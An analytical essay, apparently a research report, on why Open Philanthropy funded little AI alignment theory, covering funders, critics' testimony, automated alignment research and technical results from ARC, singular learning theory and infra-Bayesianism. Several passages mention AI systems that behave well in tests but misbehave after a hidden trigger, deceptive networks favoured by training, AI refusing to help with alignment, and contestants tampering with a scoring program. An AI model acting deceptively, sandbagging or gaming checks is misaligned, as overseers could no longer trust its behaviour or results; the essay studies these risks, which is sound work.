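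Another opportunity arose in November 2025, when Irving announced that the Alignment Project was £13 million to £17 million short of what it needed to fund its promising applications. Specialists had already read the proposals, so a donor needed very little time or expertise to help. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, and the fund grew by £12 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers, and Coefficient Giving is not among them.

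Its absence counts modestly against the explanations based on staff hours and expertise. It fits the idea that other funders were better placed, especially as Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had named UK AISI as an alternative source of money. It would also fit scepticism, but Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Irving's next organisation eight months later, which counts against that explanation. The staff may have preferred to fund a permanent team, or may have expected companies and governments to fill the funding gap without them, which largely happened.

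Delegation of theory grantmaking began in earnest in 2026. A theorist whom Coefficient Giving's staff cannot assess now has another route to its money, through Resolution's regranting budget. Moskovitz also funded part of SFF's main round that year, which gave SFF's evaluators influence over some of the fortune behind Good Ventures. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a new platform, developed from SFF's method, where donors can defer to evaluators they choose and split the cost of a grant.

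Other funders had done this for years. In 2024 SFF recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $90,000 for Manifund, all of which make or advise on grants. Together these recommendations made up 6% of the round.

There is no comparable record of Open Philanthropy passing individual theory proposals to SFF, the LTFF or Manifund between 2020 and 2025. Referrals usually happen in private, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that there were none. But a deliberate five-year division of labour would probably have left some trace, such as a grant to one of these funders earmarked for theory.

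### Limits of the comparison

These funders are less independent of one another than they appear. In 2025 the public profiles of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures showed almost no professional experience outside the effective altruism movement. A few had worked at or raised money for ordinary charities, but apparently none had made grants at a traditional foundation. People with research backgrounds outnumbered those with experience of political advocacy by about four to one.

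This census rules out two simple versions of the blind-spot explanation. Inexperience with conventional philanthropy can't explain why Open Philanthropy funded less theory than SFF, because SFF's evaluators were inexperienced too. These teams also included people who respected research. The profiles don't record who could follow a proof, which is the difference that would matter most. Open Philanthropy's staff are unlikely to have overlooked whole branches of theory by 2025, since they paid for Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the field's research agendas and papers.

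The funders also differ in how much controversy they can tolerate. Tallinn answers mainly to himself, and SFF publishes a mark beside any grant that a recommender wants to disown, so one recommender can support an odd project without committing the others to it. Moskovitz's wariness of the rationalist community may have made agent foundations awkward for Open Philanthropy to fund, but it can't explain why Open Philanthropy didn't support the complexity theorists and economists whom a British government department was willing to support.

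Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a fall in the value of AI companies would hurt both funders at once, and leaving theory to SFF was riskier than it appeared.

A few people link these funders. Soares defended MIRI's research to Open Philanthropy in 2016 and judged theory applications for SFF in 2025. Irving oversaw the review of the Alignment Project's applications, then left to found Resolution with people from Timaeus, an SFF grantee. UK AISI had planned to take new applications in the summer of 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

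## Testimony from critics and researchers about an institutional blind spot

Some critics accuse Open Philanthropy of leaving out something that its own plan needs. A LessWrong commenter made this argument under *I’m an EA who benefitted from rationality*, an essay that dates from May 2025. The commenter thought the funder was counting on AI systems to finish alignment research, while spending too little on the theory people would need in order to set those systems the right problem. The argument has five steps:

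1. Open Philanthropy expects AI systems to do much of the remaining alignment research.
2. The techniques it pays for will not work on systems far more capable than people.
3. People can't safely ask a weakly aligned, roughly human-level AI to solve alignment until they understand the problem much better.
4. That understanding has to come from mathematics and philosophy.
5. Open Philanthropy funds too little of both.

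The commenter thought this mistake might make the funder's AI safety grants harmful overall. On this view, experimental safety research also makes AI systems more useful, so it brings powerful AI closer before anyone knows what to ask it.

### Whether automated research needs theory first

Ajeya Cotra largely confirmed that people at Open Philanthropy were thinking about such a plan. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagined a window of perhaps 12 months between AI systems automating AI research and becoming too powerful to control. She wanted society to use that window to turn AI labour from building better AI towards protecting people, and called alignment the foundation of everything else. Open Philanthropy might then spend most of its money on AI labour instead of salaries, which took more than 80% of its grant money at the time. But Cotra was by then a senior adviser who no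 longer ran the technical grants, and she was describing a possible strategy rather than settled policy.

In the 2025 call, the staff also wrote that they expected many current techniques to fail on systems far more capable than people. Cotra answered that the techniques need to work only on the first systems that can do useful research. Those systems would help align the next generation, which would help align the one after. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of going well, ten in a row would succeed about 60% of the time, or about 90% of the time if each had a 99% chance. But a hidden fault could pass from one generation to the next, so the risks might not be independent.

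Much therefore depends on whether people can tell good AI research from bad. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated research could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment even if no AI system tried to sabotage it. They blame "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success and which people systematically misjudge. One of their examples is measurement. Developers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to measure a stand-in, such as honesty, and decide whether it is a good one. Another fuzzy task is choosing which lines of research deserve more resources, which is also a grantmaker's job. Extra reviewers would catch random mistakes, but not mistakes they were all inclined to make.

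Cotra shared part of this worry. She expected AI systems to be best at work where people can quickly recognise success, such as writing code that runs. But she thought the plan was most likely to fail because companies would put too little AI labour into safety, perhaps the equivalent of 100 workers out of 100,000. She thought it possible but less likely that the AI systems would be misaligned and refuse to help.

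Her colleague Joe Carlsmith proposed a way around the problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Developers would first automate research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. They would then use a great deal of that research to help automate conceptual work, which is harder to check. Carlsmith thought this had a real chance of success but could plausibly fail.

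A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress, so the supposedly easy stage may contain much of the hard one. Carlsmith agreed that scientists need conceptual thinking, but said that experiments keep correcting it and that people have a better record of judging science than philosophy. He also conceded that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If so, dangerous systems could arrive before anyone had much automated help with alignment.

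The claim that all theory has to come first is hard to defend. In his plan, Carlsmith treats formal work as something AI systems could take over early. Cotra said that if AI became really good at mathematical research, Open Philanthropy should perhaps move its technical grants towards more mathematical projects. A funder who expected this could reasonably have put off funding some neural network theory until it became cheaper.

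The same reasoning does less to justify postponing agent foundations. Much of the difficulty in that field is deciding whether a formal definition captures what people mean by an agent or a goal, which a proof checker can't settle. So the argument for doing theory first is most convincing for agent foundations, the branch that Open Philanthropy funded least.

Two of Cotra's remarks support this conclusion, although she didn't draw it. She said people should start early on whatever takes a long time or will be hardest for AI systems to do later, and her examples were stockpiling protective equipment and building public support for a treaty. She also said that a deep theoretical problem may need several insights, each building on the last, so a hundred AI systems working in parallel would still have to take the steps in order. Slow conceptual research seems to meet both of her criteria for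 starting early. She may still have left it out of her examples because she thought it unlikely to succeed at any speed.

Whether about 2% of technical giving was too little depends on that chance of success, which the commenter did not estimate. The complaint about theory in general has also weakened, because by July 2026 Open Philanthropy had committed $160 million to Geoffrey Irving's new organisation. Irving co-wrote the May 2026 warning about automated alignment research.

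### Cotra's objection to theory

Cotra had already explained her doubts in an online discussion in 2022, the year she began making grants. She wrote that the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover would be experimental, measured by either hours worked or credit for the result. She was quite sceptical of most alignment theory she had seen. The main exception was ARC's work, and she disclosed a conflict of interest because ARC's founder was her husband.

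She valued the early writing that had described the problem and persuaded people to take it seriously. But she compared those pioneers to the founder of a large company, who may end up with only about 10% of the shares. She thought much less of MIRI's attempts to solve the problem, including logical induction, the result that had helped MIRI win its larger grant in 2017.

Cotra also argued that an experiment could be valuable even if it gave readers no new insight, because it helped AI companies practise a skill they would need later. For example, if companies became very good at having AI systems point out dangers in each other's answers, people could use smarter systems safely, and those systems could do more alignment research. Oliver Habryka disagreed. He thought five years of experimental alignment research had mainly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment.

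This exchange is strong evidence for the scepticism explanation for the period between late 2022 and 2024, when Cotra ran the technical grants. She knew that she disagreed with informed people, and she chose to tell them so. Her comments don't show how closely she had studied the newer agent foundations research, so she may have rejected some of it because it resembled MIRI's.

### How a blind spot could form

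Hiring may have kept the opposing view out of the organisation. When Cotra advertised for staff in the 2023 post *New roles on my team*, an independent alignment researcher who had taken part in MATS replied that the idea of applying made them feel helpless. The researcher held essentially the same view of alignment as MIRI and John Wentworth. The team and Open Philanthropy's leaders seemed unlikely to share that view, so the researcher expected to make no difference by joining.

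The disagreement was over whether AI systems will learn to be good as reliably as they learn to be capable. According to the researcher, all the data an AI system learns from reflects one consistent physical world, so many kinds of training will lead it to accurate beliefs. Nothing comparable leads it to human values, which are complicated and partly accidents of how human brains evolved. A system could therefore learn to behave well in a few narrow settings but behave differently once it can act in many. Someone who believes this will doubt that experiments on current models show much about later ones.

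The researcher also suspected that Open Philanthropy favoured people who could make accurate, well-explained decisions quickly. Such people might be worse at noticing when they are confused, a skill that matters more in alignment than in a mature field like rocket engineering.

This is one person's reason for not applying, and the same post invited applications from specialists in alignment theory. Another reader's only hesitation was that they wanted to continue their own research. But if many people reasoned as the first researcher did, Open Philanthropy could have treated every applicant fairly and still hired few who disagreed with it. Its hiring records would not show the problem, because they would not include people who never applied.

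Cotra told 80,000 Hours that hiring was hard because she needed someone who immediately liked her approach, which was to work out detailed reasons for supporting each line of research. This requirement would not necessarily have excluded theorists.

Critics also point to advisers from AI companies. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* quotes Open Philanthropy's disclosure that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers while they worked at OpenAI. But working at an AI company doesn't reliably predict a low opinion of theory. Christiano was the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's research in 2016, and he later founded ARC. The advisers were more likely influenced by their shared interest in machine learning than by their employers.

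A preference for quick feedback is a more plausible explanation. John Wentworth begins *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth wrote that his hope of alignment researchers settling on a productive shared approach was basically dead. In another discussion, he argued that researchers get good feedback on problems they can see coming, which people would probably deal with anyway, and poor feedback on the problems that might kill everyone.

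Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants and its warnings that some work would face a high bar fit this description. But the staff preferred research they could check partly because they planned to start with it. Cotra also knew the criticism, and told 80,000 Hours that effective altruists tend to think anyone more speculative than themselves is building castles on sand and anyone less speculative is searching under the streetlight.

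The funder's preferences could also have changed what researchers chose to do. The LessWrong commenter said that promising people who wanted to work on theory were taking jobs they expected to be useless because those were the jobs available. The commenter had recently met two who had more or less burned out. Richard Ngo thinks in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers are often less open to alternatives because they want to keep their place in existing networks of power and money. A contributor to *Criticism thread*, a discussion of how Open Philanthropy could improve, complained that one grantmaker could block a project that a highly respected alignment researcher thought extremely valuable. The contributor blamed the concentration of power, not the individuals, and feared that rejected applicants would leave the field.

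If researchers respond this way, that would worsen any shortage of good proposals caused by the high-bar flag. But two cases of burnout are too few to show how common this is. Researchers also leave a subject because they have stopped making progress, as MIRI's change of direction shows.

Cotra's interview is better evidence of a weakness in how Open Philanthropy assessed research. She said that most technical grants between 2015 and 2022 seemed to depend on whether the applicant was an impressive researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted to judge grants by how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover, and to know how she would answer an informed critic, so she wrote a long memo proposing this approach. But her manager, Holden Karnofsky, had left, and the remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI. They were somewhat sceptical but let her try it, without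 debating its merits with her as she had hoped.

Her colleagues reasonably objected that the work would take months and delay grants, and that a sensible funder would probably still spread its money across several approaches afterward. The lack of scrutiny also affected experimental research, so it can't by itself explain why theory did worse. However, judging people by reputation would have put little-known researchers in agent foundations at a particular disadvantage.

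### The risk of attracting weak theory

More money would not necessarily have produced better theory. Wentworth himself said he would rather alignment had no funding than government funding, partly because he thought government funding would speed up work on making AI more capable. He also expected it to attract many people whose projects had little to do with the real problem, and who would dominate the field, set its standards and decide who received grants. Good researchers would then have trouble finding each other, and newcomers would learn from the wrong people.

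He compared this with cancer research, where he thought a tenfold cut in funding might leave the useful results roughly the same. Clinical trials eventually show which cancer treatments work, but alignment researchers have no equally good test.

Other participants thought he was too pessimistic. One argued that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics and was far from the size at which more money stops helping. The same person credited France's success in pure mathematics, with 13 of 66 Fields Medals against 15 for the United States, largely to its many secure, publicly funded research posts. Another pointed out that mathematics is a poor comparison because readers can check a proof. An alignment paper may contain valid mathematics that has no connection to real AI systems, and that connection is much harder to check.

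Wentworth was discussing governments, and he thought existing alignment funders usually understood the problem well enough to choose better projects. His opponent disagreed and said most grantmakers relied on superficial signs of quality and rarely examined technical details. Cotra's account of the years up to 2022 supports the opponent's view.

A separate discussion of whether to fund unknown young researchers in agent foundations suggests how much expertise a grantmaker would need. One participant considered the existing research among the best sources on the core problems, but said that it contained far more unnecessary material than necessary and that most people who studied it missed many of its deeper lessons. Another said that whenever they tried to use research they thought they understood, they found they hadn't understood it deeply enough. If people who value the field have this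 much trouble, Open Philanthropy's generalists had good reason to hesitate before choosing projects themselves.

A larger grant to MIRI might also have paid for dangerous work, if one participant in a discussion of *What just happened?* was right that MIRI's own strategy was to try to build an AI that could improve itself. Another participant wrote that MIRI's attempt to solve alignment had not made the world's situation significantly worse, while some writers they admired thought Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI had.

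### How much weight the testimony can bear

Many of the critics know alignment theory better than Open Philanthropy's grantmakers did, but they have seen very little of how the grantmakers made their decisions. Cotra said the organisation had once intended to publish and explain the grants it turned down, but gave up much of its early ambition for transparency. Critics therefore have to infer its beliefs from its grants and conversations. Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledged this in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He felt guilty that he had given people improvised criticisms in private that nobody had been able to challenge, so he asked readers to check one of his main beliefs before he published a full critique.

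Habryka was a well-informed critic, but he overstated his case after Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024. He wrote that he would be very surprised if Wentworth could get money from Open Philanthropy, and that he could think of nobody he credited with creating or shaping AI safety who still could. He later made exceptions for Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman. But his list of people who couldn't get money included Carlsmith, whom Open Philanthropy was paying to write about AI risk.

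Habryka said the funder had supported almost everyone on the list, directly or indirectly, in 2022. He blamed the change on its fear of controversy, which would mean it avoided these people deliberately rather than overlooking them. Another participant suggested that the organisation, with two technical grantmakers, funded little technical research of any kind. Berger has since announced that Good Ventures will consider some of the work it had excluded, so parts of Habryka's description may be out of date.

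Most of the critics work on theory or run organisations that need money, so they would benefit from a change. That doesn't make them wrong, and Cotra had her own decisions to defend. The number of public complaints is a poor guide to what most theorists think, because people who are content with a funder seldom write essays about it, and those who depend on it have reason to keep their complaints private.

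Not all theorists share Wentworth's view. He had praised ILIAD, the mathematical alignment conference, as one of the few places where research was going in the right direction. One of its organisers shared some of his concerns but objected to his dismissal of nearly everything else. The organiser called research on debate vitally important and was excited by sparse autoencoders, a mostly experimental method for finding recognisable concepts inside a neural network. The organiser thought that demonstrations of alarming AI behaviour were not deep science but probably had more influence on policy.

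Critics and staff mostly knew each other's arguments about agent foundations and disagreed about its chances of success. But the staff seem to have overlooked two questions. There is no public sign that they considered whether slow conceptual research was among the work to start early, or that they asked why people with MIRI's view of alignment were not applying for jobs. Considering both questions might have led them to hire a few more theorists and make some small grants to agent foundations. It would not necessarily have led to large grants, because Cotra's low opinion of the research didn't depend on either question.

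## Results of alignment theory since 2020 as a test of the scepticism

Ajeya Cotra and the staff who wrote the 2025 call expected most alignment theory to do less than experiments to make AI safe. Results since 2020 can show whether they were right, but not whether this opinion was why Open Philanthropy funded so little theory. If a grantmaker never opened a theorist's proposal and the project later failed, a sceptic would have been right about the project, but scepticism would not have caused the refusal. Another grantmaker might reject a proposal after studying it carefully, and the project might still succeed.

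Results in alignment theory since 2020 are evidence of why Open Philanthropy left most of the field to smaller funders only when considered alongside its response to them. If its scepticism was carefully considered, its views should change with the results. A field with little money will also produce fewer results, so a lack of them counts less against agent foundations than it would against a well-funded field.

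### Estimating very rare outputs

Open Philanthropy's staff praised ARC's research on rare outputs more than any other line of theory. The problem involves a model M, a distribution D of inputs x, and a test C that gives 1 if an output is bad and 0 if it isn't. The aim is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when bad outputs are too rare for random sampling to find even one.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation as ways to estimate how often a language model would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. They used models of one, two and four layers, and found the true frequencies by running them on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types. They tested the methods on tokens that the models chose between once in 100,000 and once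 in a billion inputs. Each method could run a model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found nothing.

Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Their main activation extrapolation method recorded the model's internal activity just before each output, split each recording into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. For example, a token might appear only when both parts are unusual, and each part might be unusual once in 30,000 inputs. The recordings would then contain about two examples of each unusual part, almost certainly in different recordings, but the artificial set would contain about five combinations that produce the token. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

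Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still thought activation extrapolation deserved more research, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. Their example was a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard way of scrambling data. Researchers can't feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but they can estimate the hash's probability by treating the outputs as random. An AI system that misbehaved only after receiving a signal its testers couldn't forge would pose the same difficulty.

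The importance sampling methods often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton corrected for this with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a scoring rule that needs no such correction. It also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into stages, so that a one-in-a-billion event becomes, for example, nine successive one-in-ten events. The method searches the model's internal activity instead of its possible inputs.

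When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, the extrapolation method did better than the new one because extrapolation tends to overestimate. A safety tester who would prefer a false alarm to a missed catastrophe might therefore choose the less accurate method. The models are tiny, however, and the failure is a single token, whereas a dangerous AI system would more likely carry out a long plan.

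### ARC's attempt to do without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for any type of network, some algorithm should be able to use a short enough explanation of the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes the network will behave on untested inputs as it does on tested ones.

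Knowing how a system is structured can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the chance of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows that it requires all three, and that they are independent, can estimate each chance separately from about three million samples in total and multiply them to get one in a billion billion. Without that knowledge, they would need about a billion billion samples. ARC expects the explanation of a real network to be far too complicated for people to understand, so an algorithm would have to use it.

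In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported its best result so far, for simple networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that is guaranteed to beat sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate, to within 30%, some probabilities that were 100 times too small for sampling to estimate with a similar amount of arithmetic. The same month, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) described methods for several other random problems, which also involved nothing learned through training.

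The best argument for this research is that, unlike experiments that only observe behaviour, it could reveal a system that behaves well in every test but would cause a catastrophe later. Developers could then train the system to reduce the estimated chance of catastrophe without having seen one.

The main objection is that the systems people worry about are trained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s algorithm tracks relatively simple relations between units and ignores more complicated ones, which training can make important. Even tiny trained networks have been hard to understand. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest one ARC had more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and that ARC had failed to understand the next largest it had studied in depth, which had 432. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand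 a single non-trivial case of finding learned structure and giving it to an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

A public contest provided another test. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited people to estimate the outputs of random networks by any method, and strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling. In the first prize round, which used networks 32 layers deep, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the next round, the organisers halved the depth and quadrupled the width to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

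Sampling did better on the deeper networks even though they had random weights. Random weights are the easier case, and ARC plans to build on it to develop methods for trained networks. The result doesn't refute ARC, which had already said that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and someone may yet find a better method.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, addresses a different question: of all the networks that fit the training data, which is training likely to produce? Its central approximation is

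F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, and log is the natural logarithm. L is the average error per example of the best network in some region of possible weights. λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of that network's complexity. F is the region's free energy, and a Bayesian learner is more likely to settle in a region where F is low.

λ measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the tolerance for error tightens. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume of nearby settings whose error is within that tolerance of the best by about 2 to the power λ, so λ is large when many weights need precise values. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. It is usually smaller in neural networks, because many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. For example, if a network multiplies a number by one weight and then by another,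 only the product of the two weights matters.

The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 50, and a complex one has L = 0.09 and λ = 200.

| Training examples | F for the simple solution | F for the complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1,460 | about 2,740 | Simple |
| 1,000,000 | about 100,700 | about 92,800 | Complex |

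The preference switches at about 182,000 examples. A learner could therefore change its way of solving a problem quite suddenly as data accumulates.

Researchers have found similar changes in small networks. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen, Jake Mendel and others studied a toy network simple enough that they could work out many of the competing solutions on paper. Ordinary training passed through the kinds of solution the theory described, from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues tracked an estimate of λ while they trained a language model with about three million parameters. Training fell into stages that matched changes in the model's abilities, such as learning to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In 2025 researchers at Timaeus measured how parts of a model of that size responded to small shifts in the data, for example towards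 legal text, and used the responses to separate parts with different functions.

The safety argument is about two networks that fit the training data equally well, one honest and one deceptive. The formula favours the one with the smaller λ. With a million examples, a difference of 1 in λ would make that network about a million times more likely, if the smaller terms that the formula omits are about equal. More data of the same kind would increase that ratio, so if the deceptive network had the smaller λ, further ordinary training would not help. A developer who understood this might change the data instead.

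However, the formula describes a Bayesian learner with a great deal of data, while companies train networks by gradient descent, which may never reach the region that the formula favours. Open Philanthropy's 2025 suggestion that theorists study this gap was therefore a good one. Nobody has calculated λ for honest and deceptive versions of a powerful system, and the measurements on small models mostly showed changes that researchers could also detect in other ways. Researchers have tested the theory on trained networks more closely than they have tested ARC's conjecture, but it provides less guidance on how to prevent a catastrophe.

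### Infra-Bayesian learning theory

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to fix a problem in the usual account of ideal reasoning. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and gives each a probability. The standard guarantees about its learning assume that the true description is on the list. But the real world includes the agent itself and other agents, so it is too complicated for any agent to describe completely.

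An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. Suppose every second digit in a sequence is zero and the other digits follow a rule too complicated for the agent to learn. The agent can adopt the hypothesis that every second digit is zero without assuming anything about the others. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result over that set. If one option pays six dollars and another pays between four and ten, depending on factors the agent can't model, the agent takes the six dollars.

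The main theorems set an upper limit on the agent's regret, the gap between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. In 2024 Kosoy proved such a limit for a family of repeated choices with uncertain rewards. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the approach to a much broader class of problems, in which the environment can react to the agent's past actions in the most damaging way its rules allow.

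Defenders can argue that even a superintelligent system will be unable to fully model the world it operates in, and that people need to know what good behaviour would mean for such a system. These theorems partly answer that question, while tests of today's models do not address it.

But the theorems are about agents designed to reason in this way, and none is about a trained neural network. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't appear to have predicted anything about how a trained network behaves. Daniel Dewey's 2017 objection, that a practical system may differ too much from the ideal to share its useful properties, therefore still applies. The guarantees also concern how much reward an agent earns, and an agent can earn a lot of reward by pursuing the wrong goal.

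### What changes when AI systems can prove theorems

AI systems can now do some of this mathematics. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on a stronger version of the matching sampling principle, their conjecture that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling. They had found estimators that did so for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model disproved the general claim with a counterexample.

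The conjecture concerned the sum of an estimator's squared errors as the number of samples grows. After n samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/n, so its total grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC had hoped that a better estimator could always keep the total finite, which would amount to a logarithmic speed-up. The disproof leaves the original principle open, because that principle only requires an estimator to match sampling.

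This is a useful division of labour, because a quick disproof can save theorists months of trying to prove something false. But people chose the conjecture, and they still have to decide what to ask next. A proof checker couldn't settle the original principle as it stands, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and relies on its researchers' judgement of which algorithms qualify.

ARC's contest illustrates how hard it is to choose the right formal problem. ARC was pleased that people could now pursue some of its core questions by improving a numerical score, and it encouraged contestants to use language models. It was less sure that entries written mainly by language models would teach it anything general, and it warned that contestants could cheat by tampering with the program that counted their arithmetic operations. The best entries in the first prize round relied on the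 sampling that ARC hoped to replace. A better score did not necessarily mean progress towards ARC's goal, so the organisers changed the problem.

The time saved by faster proofs depends on how much of a project consists of proving things. For example, if proofs make up 70% of the work and become ten times faster, the whole project becomes 2.7 times faster. If they make up 30%, it becomes only about 1.4 times faster. Infra-Bayesian researchers could benefit as much as ARC when they want a new regret bound. Faster proofs would not help either group much in deciding whether the bound or estimate would make a real system safe. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's programme is the question of what its methods should align a system to.

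AI systems are also making experiments cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems partly because public benchmarks can measure success on them, but not on harder tasks such as finding out what information a model actually has.

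Automation therefore strengthens the case for theory, but it may strengthen the case for experiments just as much or more. Automation helps most where a benchmark or proof checker can be used to check success. Theory gains an advantage over experiments only where experiments can't answer the question and someone has already stated it precisely. ARC's research on rare outputs meets both conditions better than most agent foundations work.

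### Whether the funder's view moved with the results

The sceptics have mostly been right so far about how soon theory would be useful. None of the three lines of research has produced a safety check shown to work on a system as large as those that companies deploy. Other theory has reached products sooner. Aaronson designed a way to watermark AI-written text while he was at OpenAI. OpenAI never used it, partly because it feared losing customers, but he says Google DeepMind has deployed something very similar. Watermarking helps people identify AI-written text but does little to control a system with the wrong goals.

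The dates show how Open Philanthropy responded.

| Results | Open Philanthropy's later decisions |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025: infra-Bayesian theory and its regret bounds | February 2025: high-bar flag on research into agency |
| 2023 and 2024: singular learning theory tested on small networks | January 2025: two grants to Timaeus |
| October 2024: Wu and Hilton's comparison | February 2025: rare misbehaviour named a favourite topic for researchers strong in theory |
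| May 2026: ARC's algorithm for random networks, and an AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Summer 2026: $160 million for Resolution |

Open Philanthropy responded most quickly to Wu and Hilton, asking within four months for new methods to try on their benchmark. Its staff preferred activation extrapolation even though it had scored worse in the comparison, so they had evidently considered the paper's argument as well as the scores. They also suggested developing multilevel splitting, the staged approach that Parulekar and Liu later adapted to a model's internal activity.

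Jake Mendel joined the team in November 2024, between Wu and Hilton's paper and the call, so their results were not the only change in those months. Cotra had also exempted ARC from her criticism of theory in 2022, so the staff had less scepticism to overcome. Singular learning theory is a better test because she had not exempted it. Results appeared in 2023 and early 2024, but Open Philanthropy made grants to Timaeus only in January 2025, after hiring a co-author of one of the early papers. That delay fits a lack of expertise or time better than settled scepticism, although the staff may have been waiting for Timaeus to build a record.

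The change in 2026 was much larger, and theoretical results alone can't explain it. ARC's algorithm still didn't work on trained networks, and singular learning theory had not become a practical safety method. AI's ability to help mathematicians had changed more, and Resolution's founders gave this as a reason to invest in theory. Open Philanthropy's staff had written in 2025 that AI assistants might shorten the long wait for useful results from fundamental research. Their later grants are what one would expect if that wait had been a real source of their doubts.

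There is no sign of a similar change towards agent foundations, though easier proofs should help that field too. A sceptic who mainly objected that the field was far from trained networks would have had little reason to change their mind, since infra-Bayesianism has not closed that gap. But someone who had never looked closely at the field would have behaved the same way, so we can't tell from the lack of change whether the cause was scepticism or inattention. In 2017, one respected researcher's praise for logical induction helped MIRI win a much larger grant. There is no public record that Open Philanthropy asked anyone of similar standing to assess the newer infra-Bayesian results.
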